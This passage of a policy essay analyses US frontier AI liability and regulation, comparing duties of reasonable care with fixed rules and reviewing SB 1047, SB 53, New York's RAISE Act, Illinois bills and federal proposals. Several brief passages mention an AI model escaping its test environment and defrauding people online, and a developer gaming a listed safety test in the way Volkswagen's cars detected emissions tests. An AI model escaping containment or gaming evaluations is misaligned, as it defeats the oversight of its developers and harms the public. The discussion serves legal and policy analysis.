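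Settlements with regulators can provide more practical detail. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements work much like case law, even though few of its cases had produced a judicial decision, because companies' lawyers study them to learn what the agency expects. The agency has since reached a settlement involving AI. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, alleging among other things that it had not tested the system's accuracy or tracked false alarms. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. Other shops that use facial recognition can use the complaint as a checklist of precautions.

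A settlement is a weaker guide than a judgment. It binds only the company that signs it, and no judge tests the agency's view of what was reasonable. The company may also have agreed because litigation was expensive. But settlements arrive sooner, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* the FTC's earlier complaints helped show that a hotel group had fair notice. If California and OpenAI settled on specific terms, such as an automatic shutdown whenever an agent leaves its test environment, other developers would have a good idea of what the state considered reasonable years before any appeal court ruled.

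### Ball's case against judges and juries

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, accepts that tort law should play a large part in governing how people use AI. He objects to using it to set standards for frontier development, and above all to making developers liable in negligence when customers misuse their models. He writes that judges and juries with no particular expertise would probably write the first substantive standards, and that whichever cases happened to come first would determine what those standards covered. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, and that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the most blameworthy. Because American developers are competing with China's, he thinks one bad ruling could delay the industry by far more than a month.

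Ball's deeper argument is that AI will be as fundamental as electricity. Telephone and electricity companies are not generally liable when customers use their services to commit crimes, because those services have too many uses for a provider to be responsible for them all. Ball thinks foreseeability cannot limit AI developers' liability, because everything people do involves intelligence. He imagines apes discovering a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with it.

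Negligence law would not require that absurd result, because foreseeability is only one condition of liability. A fertiliser company can foresee that a customer may build a bomb, but a plaintiff would also have to prove that the company neglected some precaution, such as refusing a large cash order from a stranger. The water seller has no precaution available, whereas an AI company can train its model to refuse some requests, monitor its use and close suspicious accounts. SB 1047 was also far narrower than Ball's example suggests, since it covered only critical harms.

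The comparison with telephones supports having someone better qualified than a jury decide what care requires, rather than leaving developers alone. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. His own proposal is a form of safe harbour that would protect developers from misuse claims if they met a private body's standards. His argument therefore depends on how good that body is.

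The objection about expertise is weaker when the state sues. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges, not juries, decide unfair-competition claims, even when the state seeks civil penalties, and judges normally decide whether to order someone to end a public nuisance. A judge can appoint a neutral expert and has to give reasons that an appeal court can check. One trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it can still frighten other developers and their insurers. Ball is right that in the 1980s unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even local governments struggling to buy insurance.

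Ball's point about open models is harder to answer. He argues that negligence would amount to strict liability for a developer that publishes its weights, because it could always have kept more control by keeping them private. That overstates the law, since a court would have to weigh the benefits of openness before finding that the developer should have kept its weights private. But the court might undervalue those benefits, because the victims would be in the courtroom and the thousands of researchers and small companies that benefit from openness would not.

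Ball's objection does not extend to cases like the Hugging Face incident. More than a year before it, he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people online, the company "could and likely should" face liability. SB 1047's single duty of reasonable care would have covered both a customer's misuse and a model's escape if they threatened a critical harm. Courts could develop the duty first in escape cases, where the developer controls the test environment, keeps the logs and has no criminal to blame.

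## Would a fixed checklist work better than a general duty?

A fixed checklist would probably work better than a general duty for the parts of AI safety that developers already understand, such as reporting incidents, and worse for the parts they are still figuring out, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Evidence from other industries is limited. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches* (2018), a research paper for the UK Government, Decker found little systematic research on how the two approaches work in practice, and noted that regulators rarely use either in pure form.

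### What it costs to write a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asks whether it is cheaper to settle what the law requires in advance, with a rule, or afterwards, with a standard. His argument has four steps:

1. Rules cost more to write, because officials have to find out in advance which conduct is safe enough.
2. Standards cost more to use. People who want to obey one have to predict what a court would decide, and in a dispute the court has to work out the answer for itself.
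3. The state pays to write a rule once, but the extra costs of a standard arise every time somebody makes a decision or a court hears a case. Rules are therefore worth their cost when the same conduct recurs often.
4. People who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to do it, which is a further advantage of rules.

Suppose detailed rules for testing frontier models would cost California $30 million more to write than a general duty, mostly because of the research needed to find out which tests work. Suppose also that, for each release, a developer would spend $2 million more on working out what the general duty requires than on reading the rules. The savings from detailed rules would cover their extra cost after 15 releases, which would take one year if five developers each released three models a year. But if new models made the rules obsolete after six months, developers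 would have saved only $15 million.

The small number of developers matters less than it seems, because Kaplow's argument depends on how many decisions the law governs. Catastrophes are rare, so courts would seldom have to apply a standard, but developers would have to consider it before every release. Rapid change is a bigger problem for rules, because it leaves less time for a rule's benefits to justify the effort of writing it.

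The example also assumes that the state can do the research. Under a general duty, five developers might each pay to answer the same question, and Ball notes that antitrust law may discourage them from sharing the results directly. But the developers have the models and many of the experts, so a state agency might pay more for worse answers.

### Notice, equal treatment and cheap enforcement

A fixed checklist might require developers to test every covered model, before release, in a virology trial with at least 300 people in each group. A developer would know what to do without asking a lawyer, and could hardly claim later that it had no notice of the rule. The same number would apply to every company. The Attorney General could prove a violation by counting the participants, before anyone was harmed and without experts arguing over what a careful company would have done.

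A rule also leaves less room for lenient judges. Under the 300-person rule, a developer that tested only 20 people in each group has broken the law, however impressive its scientists are. A rule could protect developers from harsh juries too, but the legislature would have to make compliance a complete defence to negligence, which it usually is not.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists legal certainty, formally equal treatment and cheaper enforcement among the advantages of rules. But equal treatment has a drawback, since a general principle lets a regulator be stricter with a company that has a bad record.

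Rules miss dangers that nobody listed, and they also tend to cover some cases they should not. For example, the 300-person rule would require a developer to run a virology trial on a large model that knows almost no biology.

### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

Companies can learn to satisfy a rule without doing what its drafters wanted. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how British companies dealt with tax and accounting law, called this "creative compliance". Unlike fraud, it stays within the wording of the rule.

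British company law, for example, used to define a subsidiary as a company whose parent held more than half of the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent that wanted to keep a subsidiary's debts out of its group accounts could hold exactly half of the shares and appoint half of the directors, but give its own directors more votes. It then controlled the company without legally having a subsidiary. Parliament widened the definition in 1989. Employers found similar gaps in payroll taxes. Some paid bonuses in gold bars because national insurance was due on cash, and when the government stopped that, they tried other valuables.

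A frontier developer could treat a listed test in the same way. If the law required its model to refuse 200 specified questions about growing viruses, the developer could train the model to refuse those 200 and little else. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly only during it. Volkswagen broke the law, so this was cheating rather than creative compliance, but both companies could prepare because they knew exactly what the test would be.

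McBarnet and Whelan did not think broad principles would completely stop companies from getting around the law. Companies ask the regulator how a principle applies to particular cases, and that guidance can become a new set of rules for their lawyers to work around.

### Inspectors with 31 standards and inspectors with 500

The best comparative evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad nursing home standards, including that staff should respect residents' dignity and that the home should feel homelike. By 1986, inspectors in the United States had more than 500 federal rules to check, and in most states they also checked state rules, bringing the total to over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems in *The Politics of Legalism*. They had expected inspectors to disagree constantly about the Australian standards, and at first were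 embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators.

To test the standards, the researchers had an experienced nurse visit 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated each standard separately as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", without discussing the standards during the visit. On the homelike environment, which seemed hopelessly subjective, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. It rose to 0.96 after the nurse and the team compared notes.

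American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes, with much worse results:

| Where | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Overlap in the faults cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |

After watching more than a hundred inspections in the two countries, Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the American inspectors had too many rules to keep in mind. One inspector told them that his colleagues used about a tenth of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Inspectors typically decided what was wrong with a home and then looked for a rule to cite, so the same fault might lead to one citation, three or none. One team found such serious problems in a kitchen that it had no time to check the dietary rules, so it marked them all as met, and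 a dietician had to come back two weeks later. The extra rules were meant to reduce inspectors' discretion but had increased it.

Australian teams had no fixed procedure. They could choose whom to interview, and they relied heavily on what residents told them. They could discuss all 31 standards after a visit, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. American inspectors had to pick residents at random until 1990. The Braithwaites once watched four nurses spend 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample.

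Managers also learned from detailed procedures what to prepare. If inspectors counted the residents at an activity, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. American administrators explained how to achieve "paper compliance without real compliance" by creating records that matched the inspectors' forms. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by the Braithwaites and Toni Makkai, calls this ritualism, meaning that people go through the required motions and lose sight of the goal.

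### What the nursing-home study leaves open

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and had design flaws. The figures are also hard to compare. The American percentages cover only the faults that inspectors cited, while the Australian figures cover every rating, including the good ones. Suppose two American teams each cite ten of 500 rules in the same home, and five of the citations match. The teams agree on only a third of the 15 rules that either team cited, but on 490 of all 500 rules, or 98 per cent.

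The Braithwaites have a partial answer to this. American inspectors marked most rules as met without checking them, so agreement on those rules means little. In Australia, fewer than half of the homes passed on each of 12 of the 31 standards, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as readily as about successes. But the timing of the visits also matters. The Australian nurse and team visited together, and the American study that did the same had by far the best results of the American studies.

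Consistent ratings can also be wrong. The Braithwaites think the Australian inspectors reliably found the problems that "shallow digging" could uncover and reliably missed the others. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in at least 10 per cent of cases. The Australian visits did not detect such errors.

The study did not test whether broad standards improved care, although some people have cited it for that. The Star Tribune's review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody* said that Australian homes "improved measurably" once staff no longer had to follow checklists. Australian regulation looked less successful later, though the 1987 system was long gone by then. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reported that inspectors found 45 of the 72 homes run by the country's largest provider had failed health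 and safety standards.

The study also does not separate the number of rules from their precision. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. A list of ten precise tests for frontier models would still consist of rules, but it would be much easier to remember than hundreds of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence against very long checklists than against short ones.

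Australia's broad standards also came with support that frontier AI lacks. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated the 31 standards, and 93 per cent of directors of nursing took a course on them. Inspectors discussed the standards with each home during regular visits. A duty of reasonable care that a court interprets years after a disaster is worded just as loosely but involves no such discussions, so the study supports general standards enforced by expert inspectors more than general standards enforced through lawsuits.

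### How quickly a listed test ages

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, the same month that California's legislature passed SB 1047. Legislators who wanted to measure whether a model could write sophisticated software might reasonably have chosen it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, models had seen some of the problems during training, and at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

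SWE-bench Verified tests programming, and no law relied on it, so its decline doesn't prove that a safety test would become useless as quickly. But a safety test could have the same faults. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, and could exempt a dangerous model from extra safeguards.

A test can also become too easy over time, which would matter less. If every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test is bad at ranking them, but a law may not need a ranking. For example, a law that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50 per cent on a test of dangerous biology would still require them when every model scored 95 per cent.

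A legislature can let an agency choose the test, and the agency can usually change its regulations faster than legislators can amend a statute. But even this may be too slow, judging by SB 1047's computing threshold. Ball points out that many such thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, two weeks after SB 1047 passed. The bill let the Government Operations Agency set a different number of operations, but the old figure would have applied until 2027. The agency also could not have replaced the $100 million cost threshold.

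Safety techniques can become outdated too. Schuett and colleagues note that developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human ratings of their answers. By 2024, evidence suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law that required the older method would have given developers less reason to find the newer one.

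### Starting general and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with general principles, such as requiring developers to reduce the risks of frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently hire people able to judge the results. Regulators would replace more of the principles with rules as they learned and good practice emerged.

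They propose making some requirements specific from the start. They went through nine safety practices and asked how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulations and voluntary standards. A law could already list the kinds of information that developers must report about their models. Requirements on preventing misuse or checking training data should stay general for now, because nobody knows enough to write good rules. They think even voluntary standards can be too specific too early.

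The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which they set out openly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are better placed than anyone else to invent new ones.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can nevertheless judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules.
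- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict of interest is a problem for rules too, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may look for loopholes in a rule. The last assumption fits OpenAI or Google better than a start-up that has just crossed a threshold. The claim about judging precautions is the most important, and it's plausible, since a reader can often spot a flaw in a safety argument without being able to write a better one. But spotting the flaws in a virology trial still requires knowing what a good one looks like.

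American nuclear regulation developed in the other direction, from concrete rules written by in-house experts towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues think this route would suit AI if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could develop them equally well, and if legal certainty was a priority. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. Anyone who values legal certainty more than they do, as most of SB 1047's critics did, has a reason to prefer rules sooner.

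SB 1047 followed only part of this advice. It had the general duty and outside audits, but no expert regulator to review each company's precautions before release. The August 2024 amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a new office that might have become that regulator, from the bill. Without one, it is unclear who would have learned enough to write the later rules.

Ball, writing the following year, doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. Under his proposal for a safe harbour from misuse claims, the government would license several private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. The bodies could try different technical standards and compete on cost and methods, so the country would not have to pick one level of detail for everyone. Developers would have an incentive to choose the least demanding body, so Ball includes safeguards against that. Both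 proposals need somebody outside the companies who can tell good safety work from bad, but they differ on whether a public agency or a private market would develop that skill sooner.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 1047 combined a general duty with rules that each developer had to write for itself. Under section 22603(a)(3)(B) of the California Legislature's final text, the safety and security protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to carry out the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol every year in light of new capabilities and industry best practice.

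In Kaplow's terms, each developer would have borne the cost of writing the rules for its own models, which it understood better than the state did. It could also have updated them without waiting for the state legislature. Outsiders could have checked compliance with fairly little work. A promise to "test the filter appropriately" would have been too vague, but a developer could have met the requirement by promising to have outside experts attack the filter for 400 hours, and to withhold the model if they got dangerous answers to more than 5 per cent of their questions.

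But a company could keep the more specific promise by hiring "experts" who knew little about viruses or filters. It could also fill its protocol with things that are easy to prove, such as meetings, reports and signatures. Because outsiders had to be able to check the requirements, developers had a reason to promise whatever was easiest to count. Developers also chose their own promises, whereas the American nursing-home administrators had to use forms that somebody else had designed.

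The bill required the protocol itself to meet the duty of reasonable care, so an empty one would have broken the law even if the developer followed it perfectly. Subsection (a)(8) also required developers to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures, so they could not have excused themselves by saying that their protocol did not mention a particular danger.

Both defences depend on the general duty, so they bring back its uncertainty. Auditors and the Attorney General might well have checked that a company had done its 400 hours of testing without asking whether 400 hours was enough, especially as the main penalties applied only once there was harm or an imminent threat. The design would therefore have moved much of the box-ticking inside the company, and the general duty would have mattered mostly after a disaster.

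A general duty would have had advantages over a list in the statute. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, with some redactions, so outsiders could have asked why one company promised 400 hours of testing and another 20. Five companies writing their own protocols are also less likely to overlook the same danger than five following one official list, unless they copy each other.

The rules on changing a protocol were weaker. A developer had to describe in advance how it could modify the protocol, but it had 30 days after a material change to publish the new version. It could have dropped a test on 1 March, released the model on 10 March and told the public on 30 March. The shorter protocol would still have had to meet the duty of care, but outsiders would have had no chance to object before the release. A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to publish changes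 before releasing the model.

Preventing paper compliance is harder. The Australian inspectors are a useful model because they could ignore the paperwork and ask the residents. At an AI company, inspectors could ask the staff who test the models, who would know whether a trial ended early or a manager rejected a more difficult test. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported violations to the state, but it relied on them to come forward. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices, where they could question the staff themselves.

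## What did later frontier AI laws and bills put in place of the duty?

SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own safety rules while also imposing a duty of reasonable care. The frontier AI laws states have passed since its veto keep the self-written rules but omit the duty. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 2026. Some senators had tried to bring back a duty of care, but it was unclear what that duty would have required.

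### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces such risks and protects unreleased weights. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

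SB 53 does not require a company's framework to be a good one. Suppose a framework promises a virology trial with 20 people in each group, after which the chief executive will decide whether to release the model. If the company runs the trial, reports the result truthfully and releases the model, it has complied, even if a careful developer would have recruited 300. Under SB 1047 the same framework could have broken the law, because its contents would have had to meet the duty of care.

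Under SB 53, a company could publish a report stating that its model gives novices a lot of help with viruses, that its filter stops only nine in ten attempts, and that it is releasing the model anyway because the benefits outweigh the danger. The release would not violate the law if the company's framework allowed that decision.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that no company would dare to publish such a report, because customers, insurers, legislators and the lawyers of anyone the model later harmed would read it. Incident reports also give the state information it would need to write better rules. But pressure from outside readers works only if they can understand the reports, and a company can make a weak test sound thorough without saying anything false.

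SB 53 lets each company decide how much care is enough, the question that troubled SB 1047's critics. A company that keeps its promises does not have to guess whether a court will find them sufficient, at least under this statute.

### Telling the truth about risk

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

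This ban achieves part of what a duty of care would. If a company claims that its filter stops almost every dangerous question, but the filter stopped 70 per cent in the company's own tests, the Attorney General can seek a penalty before anyone is hurt. He would only have to compare the claim with the company's records, not prove that releasing the model was careless. Companies therefore have a reason to check their claims.

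The exception also depends on reasonableness, but in a smaller role. Suppose the company honestly believed its claim about the filter but had tested the filter for only one afternoon, with ten questions. It acted in good faith, but a court might decide that the claim was unreasonable on so little evidence. How much a company must check before it makes a claim is as open to interpretation as how much care it must take before it releases a model. But a company can avoid the question about checking by claiming less. For example, a company that doesn't know whether its filter works can comply by saying so.

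### New York drops its ban on dangerous releases

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required more than disclosure. It required appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it prohibited a large developer from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", though it did not use the phrase "reasonable care". A first violation could have cost $10 million and a later one $30 million.

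New York's RAISE Act left out the more forgiving of SB 1047's two main requirements, the duty of reasonable care, and kept the stricter one. It also lacked a list of factors like the one SB 1047 would have given California courts. The objection that SB 1047 was too vague therefore applies more strongly to the RAISE Act.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to change it. New York's governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a "chapter amendment" in the next session. This amendment replaced most of the act with a version of SB 53 and removed the prohibition on release. It cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and put a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge.

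When the amended act takes effect in January 2027, New York will be able to use it to penalise a company that breaks its own safety plan or conceals an incident, but not to stop a company from releasing a model merely because the model is too dangerous.

Hochul's complaint that the act lacked specificity suggests that the vagueness objection helped change the law. But legislators could have clarified the prohibition with a knowledge condition and a list of factors instead of deleting it. Copying California also had the advantage of giving companies nearly the same rules in both states.

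### Audits

An outside audit can check whether a company followed its plan, but the disclosure laws give auditors no standard for judging whether the plan was good enough.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, combines California's approach with independent audits of large developers. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, was meant to make those who carry out legally required AI audits enrol with a state agency and follow independence rules. It put no new safety duty on developers.

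As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers. In return, certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Dean Ball proposed a similar scheme the same year, and the effect of both would have depended on how demanding the private bodies were.

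### Protection in return for reports

Illinois's SB 3444, the OpenAI-backed bill that has been back in committee since May 2026, would have given developers more protection while requiring less of them. Developers that had published the required documents would have been liable for a critical harm only if they had caused it intentionally or recklessly.

This would have answered most of the vagueness objection. A company can easily tell whether it has published a document. Recklessness is also a standard, but a company normally has to know about a serious danger and ignore it to be reckless. Few developers doing ordinary safety work would therefore worry about violating it.

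The drawback is that the developer no longer has a legal reason to take the precautions that negligence law would require. In the earlier example of an accident that would cause $1,000 million in damage, the protected developer would serve its own interests best by spending $10 million on care, although $30 million would be best for society. It would save $20 million, while its victims would bear an extra $50 million of expected harm. The developer might still spend the $30 million to avoid losing business, but only if an accident would cost it more than $400 million in lost customers and investors.

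SB 3444's recklessness condition would also reward some kinds of ignorance. A developer that finds a danger in testing and releases the model anyway may be reckless, while one that never tests for the danger has less knowledge of the risk to disregard. Published test plans would show that the test was missing, but victims would still have to prove that the company knew enough to be reckless.

SB 3444 also offered victims nothing in exchange for their right to sue, whereas the Price-Anderson Act gives victims of a nuclear accident quick payment. The bill's liability protection might have been limited, since a court in another state could apply its own negligence law to people hurt there.

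Instead of a safe harbour, a legislature can offer companies weaker protection, like the presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's repealed act, and let a victim try to prove that a company was careless. That is better for victims but gives companies less certainty, because a jury can still decide that meeting the requirements was not enough. A safe harbour gives companies complete certainty only by protecting some careless ones too.

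### The duty of care in Washington

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft federal bill, abbreviated TRUMP AMERICA AI, that again used the words "reasonable care". It would require the developer of a chatbot to "exercise reasonable care" in designing, developing and operating it. The developer would have to prevent and mitigate harms to users if a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the developer could foresee the harms and that the chatbot contributed to them.

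The duty protects only "users", so it would cover a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself but not someone infected with a disease that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help. An earlier outline of the bill, the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, had a section on catastrophic risk, under which large frontier developers would write protocols, publish reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Even Blackburn's plan therefore relied on reasonable care for everyday harms and mainly on disclosure for catastrophes. The contents page of the later draft lists no section on such protocols, but it does list a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI.

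The draft handles vagueness better than SB 1047 did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to write rules setting "minimum reasonable safeguards", which would give companies some specific requirements to follow. Under existing law, the FTC can collect a civil penalty for breaking such a rule only if the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. But the word "minimum" suggests that a company could install every listed safeguard and still be careless. The draft also lets state attorneys general sue a "covered platform", but doesn't define that term in its general definitions or its chatbot title.

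In September, senators considered a duty closer to the one in SB 1047. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

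Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as "reasonable". Terms often remain undefined while talks are unfinished, so this is little evidence of whether the senators could have defined it.

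Asking a company for proof would have moved the law back towards SB 1047's June 2024 text, which required the developer to show that its model was safe enough. It might also have made the duty easier to follow, because if the Secretary examined and accepted the proof before release, the company would have had an official answer, which SB 1047 never offered. It is unclear from the reports whether that answer would have protected the company later.

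The talks did not get that far. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. President Trump had already suggested he would not sign one. After Democrats won control of both chambers from January, Cruz said he still hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

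### The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy

The most detailed federal bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not include a duty of care. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It starts with requirements like those of SB 53 and adds two kinds of audit.

A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need to hire an outsider every year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable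 levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises this approach for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Each verification organisation would propose its own tests and measures, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. The organisation could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if the models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. Long before any court case, developers would get regular judgements from people who had seen their unredacted records.

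The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Learned Hand's formula for negligence instead compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion, an expected harm of $5 billion. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance and so prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. Leaving it out would be clearly negligent under Hand's formula but acceptable under the bill's definition, because $20 billion is more than $5 billion.

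The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the definition permits. Verification organisations could require higher standards in their own methods, but the bill's wording would give a developer a good argument against paying for the safeguards needed to meet them.

The bill also doesn't plainly require a developer to reach the acceptable level. The developer would have to hire the organisation, give it access, and answer each report within 14 days by describing what it had done or intended to do. Failing to do so would bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the listed penalties do not cover a developer that answers on time and then ignores the advice. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory, because the bill directs it to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without such rules, the test would mainly govern what the organisation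 writes in its reports.

Verification organisations would get a safe harbour that developers would not. Nobody could sue one over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Few organisations would assess a model that might contribute to trillions of dollars of damage if they had no protection from lawsuits, but this safe harbour is so broad that an organisation that did sloppy work would risk little except losing its licence.

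In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model himself. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. The summary mentions no general duty of care.

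| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would judge whether they had done enough | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft | Take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to chatbot users | The FTC, through minimum safeguards, and the courts | Not enacted |
| Senate talks | Take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks and prove it on request | The Commerce Secretary, with a role for federal courts | Stalled in September |
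| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a framework, and accept audits | Licensed private bodies, and the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish plans and accept outside reviews | Registered evaluators, and a federal judge before any halt | Private draft |

The FRONTIER Act would have replaced much of the state legislation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or reporting incidents. That wording does not cover a duty to take reasonable care, so a state might have been able to pass SB 1047's central duty again, but not the audits and incident reports that went with it. A court might still have decided that the duty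 interfered with the federal scheme.

Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, and that the full text was still not public ten days later. Under this approach, it would be unclear whether a state law with stricter audits but looser reporting deadlines is "more protective". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The current Congress ends in January, so its unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced.

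Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join the new House. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, which would give developers more specific guidance than the duty he proposed in 2024. The overview also lists two bills that would instead create new grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

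### Where the uncertainty went

The disclosure laws still contain many words that are open to interpretation, such as "material" in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But misreading them has much smaller consequences than it would have had under SB 1047. A developer unsure whether SB 53 covers a danger can add a few pages about it to its framework. Under SB 1047, a developer unsure whether a model posed an unreasonable risk might have had to run another trial or cancel the release.

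Vague wording matters more when it decides whether the government can halt a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the wording therefore covers any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster is not close. A court would probably try to give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the company might have to wait for that ruling. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issued a final order.

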